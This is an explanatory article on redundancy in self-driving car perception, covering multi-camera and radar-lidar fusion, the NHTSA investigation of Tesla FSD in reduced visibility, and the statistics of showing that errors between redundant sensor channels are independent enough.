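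A displaced camera still produces a clear image, but its calibration is wrong. A rotation does far more harm than a shift. If a bump moves a camera 10 cm sideways, objects appear 10 cm from their true positions at every distance. If it turns the camera by 1°, an object 30 m away appears off by about 0.5 m, enough to fail the strictest nuScenes limit. *NCGR* (2026) uses shifts of up to 0.1 m and rotations of up to 15° about each axis in its hardest test. A 15° rotation shifts the apparent position of an object 30 m away by almost 8 m, or about two lanes.

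Where two cameras overlap, a displaced camera can also spoil the other camera's good view. For example, the front and side cameras' features for the same pedestrian might be placed half a metre apart on the map, and the network may then report one pedestrian in the wrong place, two pedestrians or none. If each camera had its own detector, the mismatch would at least be visible, and a mismatch that always had the same size and direction would suggest that a camera had moved.

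These tests change one camera, or each camera independently, so they represent broken cables, mud and loose mounts better than fog, which affects all the forward cameras at once. A network that passes every test with a single missing camera may still fail in bad weather.

### Adding radar and lidar

Fog and low sun are strong reasons to add a different type of sensor, such as lidar or radar, although neither can detect the colour of a traffic light. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so it works in the dark. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better than visible light. Caesar and colleagues give typical ranges of 50 to 150 m for lidar and 200 to 300 m for radar, but radar locates objects less precisely.

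Networks often merge data from other sensors, such as lidar, into the same overhead map as the camera images. *CrossRay3D* (2025), a detector that uses cameras and lidar, still reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 70.6% when camera information was missing, close to the best published results. Low light is a milder test because the cameras still supply images. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) added a small correcting module to an existing camera-lidar network, which raised its mAP by 4.4 points in low light and by 1.2 points when cameras dropped out.

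Results on nuScenes probably overstate lidar's performance somewhat. Annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, so the test omits any object that both sensors missed, even if a camera captured it clearly. The test can measure how often lidar corrects a camera's errors, but it undercounts the reverse.

### Cameras outside the car

Cameras on other vehicles and roadside poles can provide larger differences in angle than the cameras on one car, and they can also see behind obstructions. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a parked van, and a pedestrian is about to step out from behind it. The car's cameras might all miss the pedestrian, however many there are, but a camera across the street sees the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before they emerge. The car covers 21 m in that time, so a warning could allow it to stop before hitting them.

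A roadside system can send the car raw images, features computed by its network, or a list of detected objects. Raw images preserve everything but need a fast connection. Features preserve less and need less capacity, but both sides must use compatible networks. A list of objects needs very little capacity and omits anything the roadside detector missed, but it gives the car a separate answer to compare with its own.

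Delay reduces the benefit. If the message takes 0.2 seconds, the car in the example still gets 1.3 seconds of warning, or 18 m. The reported positions are also out of date by then. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s has moved 0.3 m, which hardly matters, but an oncoming car at 50 km/h has moved 2.8 m. The receiving car can correct for this if the message includes the object's speed and when the picture was taken. If the reported speed is wrong by 1 m/s, the corrected position is wrong by only 0.2 m.

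The car also needs a precise estimate of its own position and heading. If its heading estimate is off by 1°, a pedestrian whom the roadside camera detects 50 m ahead appears about 0.9 m to one side of their true position. This error could make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the road, or make one pedestrian look like two. Braking whenever either source detects a person is fairly robust to such errors, unlike braking only when both detect the same person in the same place.

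*MIC-BEV* (2025) merges images from several roadside cameras into one overhead map. It weights each camera using the image features and the camera's distance and angle to each position on the map. Blanking out random cameras during training made the model more robust, because it had to learn to use the others.

Some of the network's remaining errors occurred because it gave too little weight to a camera with a useful view. Keeping each camera's answer separate might have prevented these. In other cases, the weights were reasonable but no camera had enough information, so no way of combining the views could have helped.

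A roadside camera that runs the same trained model as the car shares that model's gaps, so a different model at the roadside would be better. The largest limitation is that roadside cameras help only where someone has installed and maintained them, and a car must be able to drive safely everywhere else.

### What companies put on their cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, combines 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars in its sixth-generation system (Waymo, 2024). Their fields of view overlap all around the vehicle, and the system has a range of up to 500 m, according to the company. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that Waymo confirmed in February 2026 that the new system was ready to operate without a driver.

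Waymo removed more than half of its cameras and kept nearly all of its other sensors. It attributes the reduction partly to sharper, 17-megapixel cameras. The change also fits the evidence that a second camera with nearly the same view corrects few errors. Waymo (2021) explains that it combines different sensors to increase confidence in its detections. Lidar supplies depth and shape, while cameras pick out visual features. In its announcement, carried in CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026), the company says that the cameras have built-in cleaning systems for bad weather, and that lidar and radar take over where a camera's view is limited. Waymo (2026) adds that the radar has new algorithms for rain and snow.

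Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software now relies on cameras alone. The version in private cars, FSD (Supervised), is a driver-assistance system, so a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

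Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, uses 11 cameras in its SuperVision driver-assistance system. For driverless vehicles, it designed two subsystems that perceive the road separately, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar. This produces two results that can be compared, rather than a single merged map. The Apollo RT6, a robotaxi that the Chinese company Baidu unveiled in 2022, has 12 cameras and eight lidars.

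### Cameras alone or several types of sensor

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe because the car has to choose between them when they disagree. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina, summarises his position and adds that Tesla developed its own precise radar but abandoned it because it lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio. Supporters of cameras also point out that people drive by sight and that roads are designed for human vision. Cameras are also cheap, so Tesla can put them in millions of cars and train its models on what they record.

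The argument about disagreement is only partly convincing. Removing the radar removes the disagreement, but if the camera was wrong, the error remains and the car no longer has any sign of it. The main danger is a second sensor that often reports obstacles that aren't there, because the car must then brake unnecessarily or ignore the sensor.

An example shows how much shared causes of error matter. Suppose 1% of driving is in fog, where a camera misses 30% of obstacles and a second camera beside it misses the same ones. In clear air, each camera independently misses 0.2%. A radar misses 10% in all weather, independently of the cameras.

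| Sensors | Obstacles missed by all of them | Chance that the second misses what the first camera missed |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | 0.50% | – |
| Two cameras | 0.30% | 0.60 |
| One camera and one radar | 0.05% | 0.10 |

The radar alone misses obstacles 20 times as often as a camera, yet it corrects 90% of the camera's misses, while a second camera corrects only 40%. A sensor can therefore be valuable even if it is much less accurate than the one it supports. But the table leaves out false alarms. If the radar reported a non-existent obstacle in 0.5% of scenes, a car that braked for either sensor would brake unnecessarily at least that often, and Musk's objection would be serious.

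The dispute therefore depends on measurements of how often a particular radar or lidar misses what the cameras miss, and how many false alarms it adds. Older car radars had trouble distinguishing a bridge from a stopped car, so removing one may have done less harm than removing a modern imaging radar would. Musk reportedly accepted part of this point. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, he wrote privately that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available at the time.

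Price is becoming a weaker reason to leave out lidar. According to the Sina article, a lidar in China costs thousands of yuan, and cars priced around 100,000 yuan have begun to carry one.

### The US investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility

NHTSA is investigating crashes in which a single cause may have degraded all of a car's forward cameras. It opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this analysis as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

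The alleged defect is in Tesla's software for detecting poor camera visibility, rather than in the absence of radar itself. Tesla introduced this software when it moved to cameras alone, and it is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) raises the concern that the software fails in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before the collision. The review also found further crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

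Comparing views can't replace such a warning, because if every camera misses a stopped car, all their outputs will indicate a clear road. The autonomous vehicle needs another way to detect poor visibility, such as measuring image contrast or checking whether it can still detect distant lane markings.

Tesla began developing an update to this software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, the company said that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Even if it does, fog and dust are a different problem because they block light from the object before it reaches the camera.

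NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) asks Tesla for much of the evidence needed to judge the matter. It requests the distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. In early December, the Sina article still described the investigation as continuing, and NHTSA had announced no recall in the case.

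So far, the crashes only suggest a shared cause. The agency's documents do not compare what each camera recorded or establish that radar would have detected the vehicles ahead. Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would also require the distance driven in similar conditions. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

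The consequences of such a failure also depend on whether anyone in the car can take over. In a private Tesla, the driver can do so if warned in time. A Cybercab's passengers have no driving controls, so the car has to detect that its cameras are failing, then slow down or stop while they still work well enough for it to do so safely.

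## How to show that errors are independent enough

Independent errors would make a perception system safer and much easier to test. If developers can assume independence, they can test each channel (one complete route from a sensor to an answer) separately and multiply the failure rates. This takes far less data than testing the whole system, but the accuracy of the result depends on that assumption.

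### How long a test has to be

If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 million takes 300 million trials with no failures. If the system fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 474 million.

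Two channels with independent errors need far fewer. If each fails less than once in 10,000 trials, the product of their failure rates is below 1 in 100 million, and 30,000 clean trials per channel are enough to show this. (To be 95% confident of both limits at once, each channel needs about 37,000.)

But suppose β, the chance that the second channel errs given that the first has, is 0.4. The two then fail together once in 25,000 trials, which is 4,000 times as often as the product of their error rates. To reach 1 in 100 million, the first channel would have to fail no more than once in 40 million trials, and showing that takes 120 million trials. The second channel therefore shortens the test by a factor of 2.5, rather than by thousands.

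Gottschalk and colleagues estimated what a direct test would require for a self-driving car in Germany. In their most favourable case, they start from one fatal accident per 250 million km, require the car to be ten times safer, and allow perception to cause half of the remaining risk. Successive video frames are too alike to count as separate trials, so they count one frame for every 10 m driven. The table shows how many labelled frames the test would need.

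| System | Frames needed |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1.5 trillion |
| Two channels, independent errors | 52 million |
| Two channels, error correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion |

Labelling 1.5 trillion frames at five minutes each would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. The task becomes manageable if errors are independent, but even a correlation of 0.01 raises the labelling requirement about 700-fold. Two channels that each fail at rate p, with correlation ρ between their failures, fail together at a rate of about ρp + p². When p is tiny, almost all joint failures come from the ρp term.

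### Mobileye's argument

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) makes the best-known case for testing channels separately. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which later built the separate camera and radar-lidar subsystems described earlier. They wanted sensing errors to cause less than one accident per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

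They proposed three subsystems, based on different technologies, that decide by majority vote whether the situation is dangerous. The vote can miss a real danger or report one that isn't there, which they call a ghost. They assume that the probability of any two subsystems making the same kind of error at the same time is at most c × p², where p is the highest error rate of any subsystem and c is a constant. If errors are independent, c is 1.

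The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of a miss is at most 3cp². The same limit applies to ghosts, so the total is at most 6cp². With c = 1 and p = 1 in 100,000, this limit is 0.6 per billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 100,000 examples can replace a billion.

That is slightly optimistic even for independent errors. By the 3/n rule, 100,000 hours without an error show only that p is below 3 in 100,000, and reaching the target takes about 230,000 hours per subsystem. But this correction is small compared with the uncertainty about c.

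Here, c is β divided by the second subsystem's error rate, so treating c as a constant assumes that β shrinks as the subsystems improve. β may not shrink, because developers tend to fix the easiest errors, and those caused by fog or an unfamiliar object can remain. If β stayed at 0.4 while p fell to 1 in 100,000, c would be 40,000 and the limit of 6cp² would be 24,000 times the target.

The paper supports its assumption by reasoning about sensors and gives no measurements. Radar works in bad weather but metal objects can confuse it, whereas a camera has the opposite weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects in fog while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there, so the two seldom make the same kind of error. These are plausible reasons to expect a low c, but none of them applies to two cameras that feed one model, because both are subject to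 the same weather and the same gaps in the model's training.

### Later versions of the argument

Weast (2020), who worked at Intel when it owned Mobileye, argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that if a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel each go 10,000 hours between dangerous failures, they will fail together only once in 100 million hours. He contrasts this with testing a single channel for 10 million hours, which he equates with 30 billion miles at 30 mph. The correct figure is 300 million miles, so the direct test is more feasible than he suggests, though still very long.

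Multiplying hours in this way also gives a result that depends on the unit of time. Each channel goes 600,000 minutes between failures, and squaring that gives 360 billion minutes, or 6 billion hours. The calculation in hours gives the chance that both channels fail within the same hour, while the one in minutes gives the chance that they fail within the same minute. The figure of 100 million hours is therefore cautious for brief, independent failures. Neither calculation is valid if one fog bank disables both channels.

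Weast counts only failures that could make the car drive unsafely. Missing another car in one video frame out of 60 usually doesn't matter. This definition is sensible, but it means β has to be measured for dangerous failures too. β may be higher for them than for errors in general, because an error has to last to become dangerous, and lasting errors are more likely to have a shared cause.

Weast's version is also more lenient about ghosts, which are detections of obstacles that aren't there. The 2017 paper counts them as safety failures because braking hard for no reason can cause a collision from behind. Weast says they cause only discomfort as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. The difference matters most for a car that brakes when either channel reports an obstacle.

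Mobileye has continued to use the argument. Its *True Redundancy* says that separate channels need only tens of thousands of hours of test data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensors early. The company's description of its safety method says that splitting the system by sensor type increases independence, and treats the chance of a joint miss as the product of the separate chances (Mobileye). The slides *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* (Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz) extend the majority rule to answers that aren't yes or no, such as the position of a lane. One system proposes an answer, a second checks it, and a third replaces it if the check fails. The slides state that this works only if the errors are independent.

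Critics have also focused on independence. MacSurfer's *Car safety* describes a version with 30,000 hours per channel, which multiply to about a billion, and says it is "far from clear" that the two channels fail independently.

BMW used a similar calculation to explain the safety case for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a camera, a lidar and a radar face 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them respectively. If their errors are independent, a two-out-of-three vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Showing this directly would take about 100,000 successful stops, so assuming independence reduces the testing needed by a factor of 100.

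The same 1,000 encounters provide very little evidence about whether the assumption is true. Even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian, the 3/n rule would show only that the vote fails less than 3 times in 1,000, a limit about 270 times the calculated rate. Werling and colleagues present independence as a starting assumption, and their full method models causes that affect several parts of the car at once. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop, so treating the two effects as unrelated would underestimate the risk.

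### Correlation between separately trained networks

The experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, mentioned earlier, show that the errors of separately built networks can be far from independent. Pairs of small networks classified handwritten letters and the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten categories. The table compares pairs that shared their training data, design and method of setting the starting weights with pairs that shared none of these.

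| | Letters, correlation | Letters, β | Photographs, correlation | Photographs, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Nothing shared | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The values of β follow from the published correlations and average error rates, assuming both networks in a pair are equally accurate. Only separate training data made a clear difference. Changing the design or starting weights had almost no effect, although the two designs differed by just one layer.

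They also sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. In the groups where the networks were most confident, the correlations between their errors were close to 1. In the most uncertain group, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45. Confident errors were rare, but when one network made one, the other nearly always did too. A system that accepts two confident answers because they agree would not catch these errors.

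In the experiment with five views of three-dimensional digits, the average correlation was only about 0.25. With error rates of around 25%, this corresponds to a β of about 0.44. All five networks were wrong on about 3% of the digits, roughly 30 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Each view had its own network, so one model processing all five views could well have done worse.

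Gottschalk and colleagues conclude from the lowest correlations they measured that redundancy could reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten. That reduction would help, but a direct test would still need far too much data to be practical. The networks and images were small, so these values do not apply to a car's detector. The β of 0.80 for neighbouring cameras in the CARLA simulation is closer to that case, and it would shorten a test by a factor of only 1.25.

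### Why testing alone can't prove independence

For very rare failures, a developer can't justify a short test by measuring β first, because measuring β takes as much data as the direct test.

Suppose two channels each fail once in 10,000 trials, and the target for joint failures is 1 in 100 million. β must be below 1 in 10,000. Showing this by the 3/n rule takes 30,000 errors by the first channel, none of which the second repeats. At one error per 10,000 trials, collecting them takes 300 million trials, the same number needed to test the joint failure rate directly. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the standard formula for the uncertainty of a correlation.

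Larger values of β are much easier to measure. If the first view makes 30 errors and the second repeats none of them, that is enough to show that β is below about 0.1. If the first view errs on 2% of pedestrians, collecting 30 errors takes about 1,500 pedestrians. A road test can therefore be used to distinguish a useful second view from a nearly useless one, but not to show that the two views are independent to one part in 10,000. Evidence for that has to come largely from the design, for example from sensors that work on different physical principles.

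### Estimating error rates without labels

Labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to do without them. Berk and colleagues (2019) studied how to estimate the error rates of a car's sensors by comparing redundant sensors with each other, without a record of what was on the road. The basic idea is that sensors that often disagree must often be wrong.

With three views and a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead, the calculation is simple. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two views and d₁₂ the share of scenes in which they disagree. If their errors are independent, and false alarms and misses are equally likely, then:

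1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Three views give three such equations for three unknown error rates. If every pair disagrees in 3.92% of scenes, each view has an error rate of 2%.

Now suppose that in another 1% of scenes, fog makes all three views give the same wrong answer. The disagreement rate hardly changes, so the method still estimates an error rate of about 2% when the true rate is 3%. Its estimate of joint failures is much further off, because it implies that all three views fail together in about 8 scenes in a million, when they do so in about 1 in 100. The method can't detect errors that all views share because the views agree in those scenes, just as they do when they are all correct.

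Two views give even less information. If both have error rate f, they disagree in a fraction 2f(1 − β) of scenes. A disagreement rate of 2.8% could mean an error rate of 2% with a β of 0.3, or an error rate of 14% with a β of 0.9. If β is 1, the views never disagree and the model appears perfect.

More elaborate statistical models can allow for correlated errors, but they need extra assumptions or some labelled data. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a stronger network provisionally labels a large set of images, and engineers use a smaller, properly labelled set to check how well disagreements with that network match real errors. The stronger network can run on a large computer outside the car, but it may still fail on the same kinds of images as the smaller network.

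### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, requires engineers to analyse dependent failures before they rely on redundancy. Dependent failures include common-cause failures, where one event disables both channels, and cascading failures, where a failure in one channel causes the other to fail. Engineers have to look for causes such as a shared power supply, shared software or identical parts.

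The standard assigns each safety requirement a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Under decomposition, two sufficiently independent channels can share a requirement, and each may then meet a lower level. However, Werling and colleagues point out that each channel must also be able to fulfil the original requirement by itself, which a perception channel that sometimes misses a pedestrian can't do. In their framework, the camera, radar and lidar channels therefore all keep the original level, even though they use different types of sensor. A lower level is much harder to justify for two views through one model.

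ISO 21448 is more relevant to recognition errors, since it covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken. For cars that drive without constant supervision, it suggests dividing an acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for its parts. Werling and colleagues criticise the standard for being vague about how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, adds guidance on data and tools but assumes someone has already set the error rates the AI must achieve.

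None of the three gives a value of β below which two views count as independent. In practice, whether they do depends on the type of failure. Two cameras with separate cables, power supplies and processors can reasonably count as independent for many hardware faults. For recognition errors, the shared model is a common cause, so engineers should treat the two views as one channel with a lower error rate, βf, and claim no more than the reduction they have measured.

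Some developers look for independence outside machine learning. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) backs up AI-based perception with a simpler path that uses no AI. This path is meant to keep working in scenes unlike any in the training data, the scenes where a second view through the same model is least likely to help.

The safety requirement is lower when a driver supervises the car. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that is allowed one gentle failure per 1,000 hours because the driver can correct it. About 3,000 hours of driving without a failure would show that the system meets this limit, with no assumption about independence.

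### A procedure for measuring the repeat-error rate

A test can show how much a second view helps and where it doesn't, but it can't prove near-perfect independence. The following procedure works for two cameras and one model.

1. **Define an error.** For example, the model errs if it hasn't detected a pedestrian by the time the car must start braking. Count each pedestrian once, not once per video frame.
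2. **Record both images together.** Run the model on each and save the two outputs, along with the weather, the light, the distance and the type of object. Keep the images so that a new version of the model can go through the same test.
3. **Establish what was really there.** Use human labels, another type of sensor or dummies at known positions on a test track. Objects that both views missed must be in the data, because they are the repeated errors.
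4. **Count errors for each condition.** Let m be the number of errors on the first view and k the number that the second view repeats. The estimate of β is k/m.
5. **Calculate a confidence interval** for each estimate, then look for conditions where β is close to 1.
6. **Swap the views and repeat,** since β can depend on which one comes first.

Engineers need to label the scenes in which the two views disagree and also a random sample of those in which they agree. Labelling only the disagreements would cost less, but when both views miss a pedestrian, they agree, so the sample would contain none of the repeated misses and the estimate of β would be zero.

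The table shows what the results might look like for 20,000 pedestrians. All the counts are invented.

| Condition | Pedestrians | Missed in first view (m) | Missed in both (k) | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, under 30 m | 12,000 | 150 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.06–0.16 |
| Clear day, over 30 m | 6,000 | 180 | 54 | 0.30 | 0.24–0.37 |
| Clear night | 1,700 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.45–0.74 |
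| Fog | 300 | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.74–0.97 |
| All | 20,000 | 400 | 120 | 0.30 | 0.26–0.35 |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which works well for small counts and for values near 0 or 1:

centre = (k + 1.92)/(m + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96/(m + 3.84) × √(k(m − k)/m + 0.96)

For fog, the centre is 28.92/33.84, or 0.855. The half-width is 1.96/33.84 × √(2.7 + 0.96), or 0.111, so the interval runs from 0.74 to 0.97. The simpler textbook formula gives 0.79 to 1.01, which includes impossible values above 1.

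The overall β of 0.30 doesn't describe good or bad conditions well. On a clear day, the second camera catches nine out of ten of the first camera's misses at short range, but in fog it catches only one in ten. Fog accounts for 1.5% of the pedestrians but 22.5% of the joint misses. If the car moved to a city where 10% of encounters happened in fog, the overall β would rise to about 0.49, even with the same cameras and model.

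The width of an interval depends on the number of errors, not on the number of pedestrians, so a very good model needs a long test even for a rough estimate of β. If the first view has made only 12 errors in some condition and the second has repeated none, β could still be as high as 0.22. Engineers can collect more errors by driving in fog or at night, but they then have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs in ordinary use.

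The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If all 30 misses in fog happened on the same two mornings, they contain much less information than 30 misses on different days, and the interval should be wider. One remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole drives instead of single pedestrians.

Conditions can also interact. Werling and colleagues give the invented example of a track test that measures how far away a sensor detects a car blocking part of the lane. Changing one factor at a time took 100 runs and didn't show that the blocking car's angle mattered, because the angle made no difference at low speed. Testing all 16 combinations of four factors revealed the effect in 96 runs. Similarly, β might be low in daytime rain and on dry nights but high on rainy nights, when both cameras face the same reflections from the road.

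The rate at which two views agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, is a poor measure of whether their errors are independent. With an error rate of 2% in each view and a β of 0.3, the views agree in 97.2% of cases, which makes them look almost identical, but independent errors would already give 96.1%. In *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety*, Filipiuk and Singh compare models using error consistency, which corrects for the agreement expected from independent errors. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 when the errors always coincide. In this example it is 0.29, the same as the correlation between the errors.
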